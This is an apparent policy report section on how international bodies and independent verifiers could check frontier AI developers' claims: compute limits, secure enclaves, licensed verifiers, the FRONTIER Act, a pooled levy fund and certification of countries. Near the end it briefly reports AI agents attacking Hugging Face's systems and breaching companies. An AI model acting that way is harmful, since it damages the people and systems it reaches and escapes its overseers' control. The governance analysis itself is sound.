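Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design and introduce dozens of methods. The estimates most relevant to checking developers' claims are these:

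| Method | Technical feasibility | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips and their locations | High | Under 1 |
| Whistle-blowers, interviews and spies | High | Under 1 |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | High | 1–2 |
| Inspectors who read a developer's code | Medium | 1–2 |
| Secure enclaves | Medium | 1–4 |
| Rerunning parts of training | Medium | 1–5 |
| Tamper-proof monitoring devices attached to chips | Medium | 2–5 |
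| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 |

"High" means they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They had low confidence in most of the figures and called their own assumptions "very optimistic". They assumed that governments would care as much about AI risk as the United States did about terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Their timelines start when governments make that commitment, so the two years since November 2024 may not count.

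The limit on data links deserves more attention than it gets, because inspectors could check it without seeing any code or weights. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a much smaller group can answer users' questions. Inspectors from any country could look at the cables and confirm that fast ones connect the chips only in groups of, say, 128, with slow links between groups. However, researchers are getting better at training over slow connections, so the limit may not work for long.

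Scher and Thiergart also point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. Until a trusted chip exists, inspectors can live at the data centre, watch the machines and limit their contact with home. Governments could set this up much sooner, but the body would again depend on the inspectors' integrity and on the host letting them stay.

### What people still have to decide

Even if every party agrees that a developer used fewer than 10^25 operations to train a model, the model might still be dangerous, because better methods produce more capable models with the same computing. Someone therefore has to choose what to test, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats that choice as a separate problem from checking compliance. A company that could not influence the checking would have more reason to influence the choice of rules, much as West Germany and Japan helped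 to limit what nuclear inspectors could look for.

Someone also has to decide what result is acceptable. Perfect recomputation might establish that a model completes a dangerous laboratory task in 4% of attempts, but governments could still disagree about whether 4% is too much. A failed match can also be ambiguous, since a faulty chip may have caused it. Baker and his colleagues suggest a series of responses that includes a request for clarification, a closer investigation, a temporary shutdown of the data centre and partial penalties. People would have to choose among these and decide whether to blame the developer, the company that rented it the chips or the government behind them. A body that feared losing a large contributor could accept all the measurements and still choose the mildest response.

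The signature that makes an enclave's result believable normally depends on the chip's maker. For most frontier models that is Nvidia, an American company that sells to the developers. An international body that relied on Nvidia's signatures would be asking China to trust an American supplier. If it bought its machines from Huawei instead, the United States would object for the same reason.

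## Proposed designs for an independent verifier

Even with better measurements, an institution still has to hire the testers and publish what they find. Most of the detailed designs are American proposals for a national body. An international body could borrow their funding and staffing arrangements, and would probably need national laws like the ones they propose to enter a developer's offices.

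| Design | Who pays | Staff | Access | Publication | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifier | The developer | A licensed firm the developer picks | The law, if it makes verification compulsory | Mostly reports to the licensing agency | The developer, by changing firms; the agency, by revoking a licence |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through premiums | The insurer | The insurance contract | Usually nobody publishes | Either side, at renewal |
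| Pooled fund | Developers, through a compulsory fee | Firms that an administrator assigns | The law, with an arbitrator for disputes | A short public statement; the full report stays confidential | The legislature |
| Public auditor | Taxpayers, perhaps with industry fees | The government | The law or an agreement | The government | The government |
| Agency on the IAEA model | Member states | The agency | Each state, under a treaty | The agency's board | Any state that leaves |
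| Certification of countries | Member states | The organisation | The government under review | The organisation | A state that gives up its certificate |

### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea of regulatory markets. In such a market, a government decides what outcome it wants, such as a very low chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and licenses private firms to work out how to check for it. Developers must buy oversight from one of these firms. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, explains the appeal. Legislators understand these systems less well than the companies do, and fixed rules go out of date, while competing private firms have a reason to keep their methods current.

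Fathom, an American non-profit, turned a related plan by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation. Fathom calls the private verifiers independent verification organisations (IVOs). Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which developers opt in to verification and get "legal clarity" in return. Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations.

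American states have tried several versions of independent verification. Connecticut's pilot scheme will approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates can help a company defend itself in a civil case. Under Illinois' SB 315, yearly audits begin in 2028. Auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier developers, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, SB 315 names no authority to decide who qualifies. It is hard to call a firm financially independent of a developer that hires it every year, unless the phrase refers only to other ties, such as owning shares.

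Reports differ on whether California's SB 813 became law. Kalkar and colleagues list it as a law enacted in September 2026, under which a state agency designates verifiers but developers don't have to use them. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed, and says it would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met a private organisation's standards. Legislators may have dropped the shield and passed the rest. The shield was the most worrying part, because it would have given developers a direct financial interest in having lenient verifiers.

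### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious version is a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill's strictest rules apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that each of these developers would have to retain a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model, even for internal use, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. Defying a suspension order could cost the developer $10 million per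 violation per day.

This would be a great improvement on the access that METR and Apollo have now, because a developer could not refuse it. The bill also gives verifiers a reason to report bad news. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier would lose its licence if models it verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, this widens the gap between what the verifier earns by handing over proof and what it earns by reporting nothing. But the threat only works if somebody eventually discovers that the models were not safe enough.

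The standard itself leaves much room for leniency. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. A verifier would therefore have to weigh new medicines, for example, against a small chance of a deadly accident. Two honest firms could easily disagree, and a developer could hire the one that valued the medicines more.

Under the bill, the home state would keep considerable control. The commerce secretary would appoint the official who licenses verifiers, so a verifier whose findings embarrassed the administration would still depend on it for a licence. The bill also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, which apparently leaves much of the government's use of AI outside the assessment.

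On the other hand, the bill would limit the government. Federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders, and each full order would need a written finding that the developer could challenge in court. The June suspension of Anthropic's models, which relied on export-control law, had no such process. An administration that used that law again might still avoid these limits.

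The Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill and likes that it uses the industry's specialists and lets the Commerce Department intervene only when danger is imminent. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit rules, such as those in Illinois' SB 315. State attorneys general could still choose to receive reports and sue over violations, so the bill would have a second set of enforcers who answer to different political authorities.

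### Who hires the verifier, and the insurance alternative

AI Frontiers objects that under all these laws and bills, developers would typically choose and pay the firms that certify them. The laboratory evidence on auditors supports the objection to developers choosing their certifiers.

In theory, a verifier with many clients would resist capture because it would not risk its reputation for one of them. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, reviews how this theory fared in financial markets. It fails when outsiders cannot tell that the gatekeeper made a mistake, or when one client's fees are worth more to the gatekeeper than its reputation. Both conditions hold in frontier AI, where the evidence is secret and there are very few clients. A gatekeeper may even win business by being known as accommodating. Langenbucher recommends accreditation, independence rules, and a body inside the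 client, similar to a company's audit committee, to deal with the gatekeeper.

The best-known reply from supporters is *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield point out that the public learnt of that summer's hacking incidents only because companies disclosed them, and that the FRONTIER Act would create a profession of outsiders who could check developers' claims. They compare this to aviation, where Boeing does not decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly.

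Boeing is an awkward example because American regulators had delegated much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Freedman and Hadfield make a good case for having verifiers, but they do not answer AI Frontiers' objection because they do not discuss who should choose the verifier.

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with the insurer assessing the risk. A developer could still shop around, but an insurer that underestimated the danger to win a client would have to pay if an accident happened. The idea has a precedent in Germany, where, according to Koivula and Tlaie, a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than twenty entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured boilers. That association was the forerunner of today's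 TÜV inspection companies.

Insurance works less well for very large disasters. Suppose a careless inspection adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident. An insurer that covers the whole loss expects to pay $10 million more a year, so it has that much reason to inspect carefully. If the accident would cost $100 billion but the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer still expects to pay only $10 million more a year, while everyone else expects to lose $990 million more. The insurer would inspect far less carefully than the public would want.

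Boilers also exploded often enough for insurers to learn from past claims. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers cannot yet price catastrophic AI risk because they have no trusted third party to assess it. If they are right, insurers need independent verifiers first, so insurance cannot replace them. Insurance could still help with moderate harms, such as a hacked company's losses. However, an insurer's findings would normally stay private, and the policy would do little for people in countries whose courts have no power over the developer.

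### How a compulsory pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues deal directly with the choice of verifier. Their November 2026 proposal keeps the licensed firms but takes hiring away from the developer:

1. A law obliges companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on how much work their models will need, with a sliding scale for smaller companies.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. A public body approves its budget and fees, and somebody independent audits its accounts every year.
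3. The administrator divides the money between evaluations, a protected reserve, research and training, public reporting, and its own costs. The reserve pays for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto them.
4. Verifiers bid for each job with a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee rejects inadequate plans before it compares prices, and rotates the work among qualified firms. The developer can object to a firm because of a documented conflict or a lack of skill, but cannot pick another.
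5. The fund pays the verifier for completing agreed stages of work. It pays no more for a favourable result, or for finding more failures.

If a developer refuses to hand over evidence, an arbitrator settles the dispute. A verifier can also report that it had insufficient evidence, so a developer cannot pass by withholding information. Without that option, an evaluator under pressure today may have to choose between a weak endorsement and an accusation it cannot support.

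The proposal is more cautious about publication, giving the full report only to the company and the oversight body. The public gets a statement of what the verifier examined, the overall result and its limits. An oversight body that wanted to protect a national champion could therefore keep the most damaging details private.

The proposal's two main precedents each support only part of it. Since 2002, American public companies have had to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work. This arrangement shows that a compulsory fee can fund an overseer. But those companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the Gujarat experiment is the better precedent for assigning evaluators.

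Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. The agency still decides which drugs to approve, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the agency negotiates review deadlines with the industry before each renewal. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. The agency disputed their data. AI developers release new models about every two months, so they would probably press for short deadlines too.

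A pooled fund would also make every verifier dependent on one customer. If the fund's administrator disliked harsh reports, perhaps because the government that appointed it did, a strict firm would have no other client to keep it in business. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that insulating the oversight body from politics may be wise, and acknowledge that most of the institutions in their plan do not yet exist. Some of the researchers work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could benefit from such a fund. That does not make the design worse, but it is a reason to look carefully at their argument that verifiers should examine many AI systems besides frontier models.

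### What a levy could raise

A levy of 0.1% on revenue, for example, would raise about $135 million a year for a fund from OpenAI and Anthropic at their reported revenue run rates, which project recent revenue over a whole year. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual run rate near $70 billion. Reuters had reported in August, from one source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Nobody has published an audit of either figure.

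The IAEA's regular safeguards budget was roughly €160 million a year in the mid-2020s, and its inspectors cover more than a thousand facilities. A levy on two companies could raise about two-thirds to three-quarters of that amount to inspect a handful of developers. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year with equipment, the levy would pay for 270, more than an inspectorate could quickly find. It would also cover several audits at the upper AI Assurance Levels. Koivula and Tlaie's voluntary version would take 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million from each of the largest companies.

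If OpenAI stopped paying, the fund would lose 52% of its income. To make up the difference, the administrator would have to charge Anthropic 0.21%, which would give Anthropic a reason to leave too. A reserve would help, but if the administrator saved a tenth of the levy each year, it would need just over five years to cover one year of OpenAI's payments.

If more companies paid into the fund, one company's withdrawal would do less damage. With five equal payers, the fund would lose 20% of its income. A compulsory levy would be safer still, because a company could not leave. But if all the payers are American, the US Congress could end the whole levy with one vote. To survive a dispute with Washington, an international fund would need either a second source of income or a guarantee from its members to provide the money for several years.

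A trust can partly protect a reviewer from the company that funds it, as with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust and cannot take it back. No one, including Meta, can end a board member's contract without the consent of separate trustees. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

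### An industry-funded regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises stockbrokers and is funded by the industry. Developers, including Google, would submit models for review up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States.

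Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think an independent verifier could work if its designers divided the funding. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment but not for the people who decide what "safe" means. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. Multi-year agreements would tie funding to model access, including access to unreleased systems, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

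Nguyen and colleagues also want to reserve seats for allied governments, because the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan would be reluctant to accept an American industry body's judgement. Seats would let allies see and question the work but would not oblige the US government to share a model, and the dispute over British access shows why that matters. The body would also be a prime target for spies, which would strengthen the US government's case for excluding foreigners.

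### When governments should do the testing

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) argues that public bodies should themselves examine the most dangerous and secret parts of AI systems. It compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, telecommunications, finance and medical software. Public bodies did more of the auditing where third parties could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. In aviation, they helped to design audits, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence under public supervision.

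Frontier models score high on all four conditions. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms, under public supervision, could handle tests that only query a model and most checks of company governance and security. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff.

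The study describes how governments have divided the work, and acknowledges that it doesn't show which division works best. It assumes that regimes are more effective when the type of auditor suits the type of risk, which nine cases can't establish. The 737 MAX case also shows that a formally public regime can still leave important checks to the company.

The study also looked only at audits within one country, where the government's interests are at least supposed to match the public's. A foreign government would see that country's public auditor as a rival's agent. Public auditors would be most useful to an international body in pairs, with each repeating some of the other's tests.

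### An inspectorate on the IAEA model

A treaty could give an international agency its own inspectors and a legal right to visit developers. Of these designs, this would bind a developer's home state most strongly, because blocking a visit would violate the treaty.

An international AI agency would be able to verify a developer's claims only if the developer's state joined. The nuclear system avoided this problem by exempting the most powerful countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires other members to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France only offer some civilian facilities voluntarily. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to focus on the United States and China, which have the most to inspect, and neither has ever accepted inspection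 of all its nuclear material.

The two countries might agree if each feared the other's models more than it valued its own secrecy. Until then, an agency could begin with willing states and the models sold in their markets. Like the EU AI Office, it would miss systems that developers use only at home.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would check whether each country's oversight of AI met an agreed standard, and would certify countries rather than companies. They drew on aviation, where an international organisation audits national safety authorities, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well countries prevent money laundering.

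Certified countries would enforce the standard through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. A government that let its developers skip their evaluations would risk losing them foreign customers, which could put pressure on it even if it had signed no agreement. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* supports a similar plan, in which developers would prove their safety to national authorities. An international body would check the national rules and could make market access depend on them.

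The international inspectors would not need to see a developer's model weights, which avoids much of the dispute over secrecy but also makes the inspectors easier to deceive. If a developer had captured its national regulator, the regulator's files might show no sign of it. To detect the capture, the inspectors would have to repeat some of the regulator's tests, which would raise the problem of access again.

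The verifier would also have to be willing to fail a powerful member. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force gave the United States its lowest grade for identifying the real owners of companies, but left it off the public list of countries with serious weaknesses. Refusing to certify the United States would be even harder if other countries relied on American models, since the import ban would hurt the countries that imposed it. The Netherlands could in theory withhold chip-making machines, and Taiwan could withhold chips, but Taiwan depends heavily on American military support, and the Netherlands relies on it through NATO. Certification would therefore bind middle-sized countries better than the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

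### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body with a much narrower job. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the body would keep an eventually public register of serious incidents and set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks. At first, developers would have to keep these models disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight. In 2024, a group of scientists had called for cooperating national AI authorities and, in time, an international body, according to Fortune (2024).

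Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. The letter partly supports this view. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes it as calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". But an inspector can also prevent ordinary negligence, and it is easier to check whether a test machine has an internet connection than whether a model is dangerous.

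The plan's main advantage is its narrow scope, because governments that disagree about superintelligence can still agree that test models should not break into other people's computers. An incident register would also be harder for a home state to control if victims could report to it. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July attack on its systems before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. But some victims never notice an attack. Freedman and Hadfield point out that nobody detected Anthropic's breaches of three companies when they happened.

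As reported, the letter does not explain how the body would make a government admit inspectors or report an incident. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said days earlier the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, so even a sympathetic government may not see the need for a new body.

### Whom people say they would trust

Fathom's 2025 poll of Americans found that 56% would entrust the rules for AI to "independent subject matter experts". It also found that 67% had a positive impression of independent verification organisations and 70% thought they were "an important first step". Fathom campaigns for these organisations, and "an important first step" is an easy description to agree with.

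A September 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, which has no such stake, found that 86% of Americans favoured compulsory "independent safety standards" for AI developers even if they slowed development. Kalkar and colleagues, who cite both polls, give neither the sample sizes nor the full questions. Almost everyone likes the word "independent", so the results show demand for outside checks but are weak evidence of support for any particular design. Neither result shows what people would think of a verifier chosen by the developer.

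The non-partisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Similarly, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Neither a government auditor nor a private one hired by companies would start with much trust from these groups.

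AI researchers may be more willing to trust an international body. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading AI conferences. Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public's best interests, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national armed forces. The survey took place in 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, and researchers who trust the United Nations in general may not trust its inspectors with a secret model.

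A verifier's nationality seems to matter to people outside the United States. In 2025 Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. An American licence would therefore do little to reassure many of the people who use American models, however strict the verifier was.
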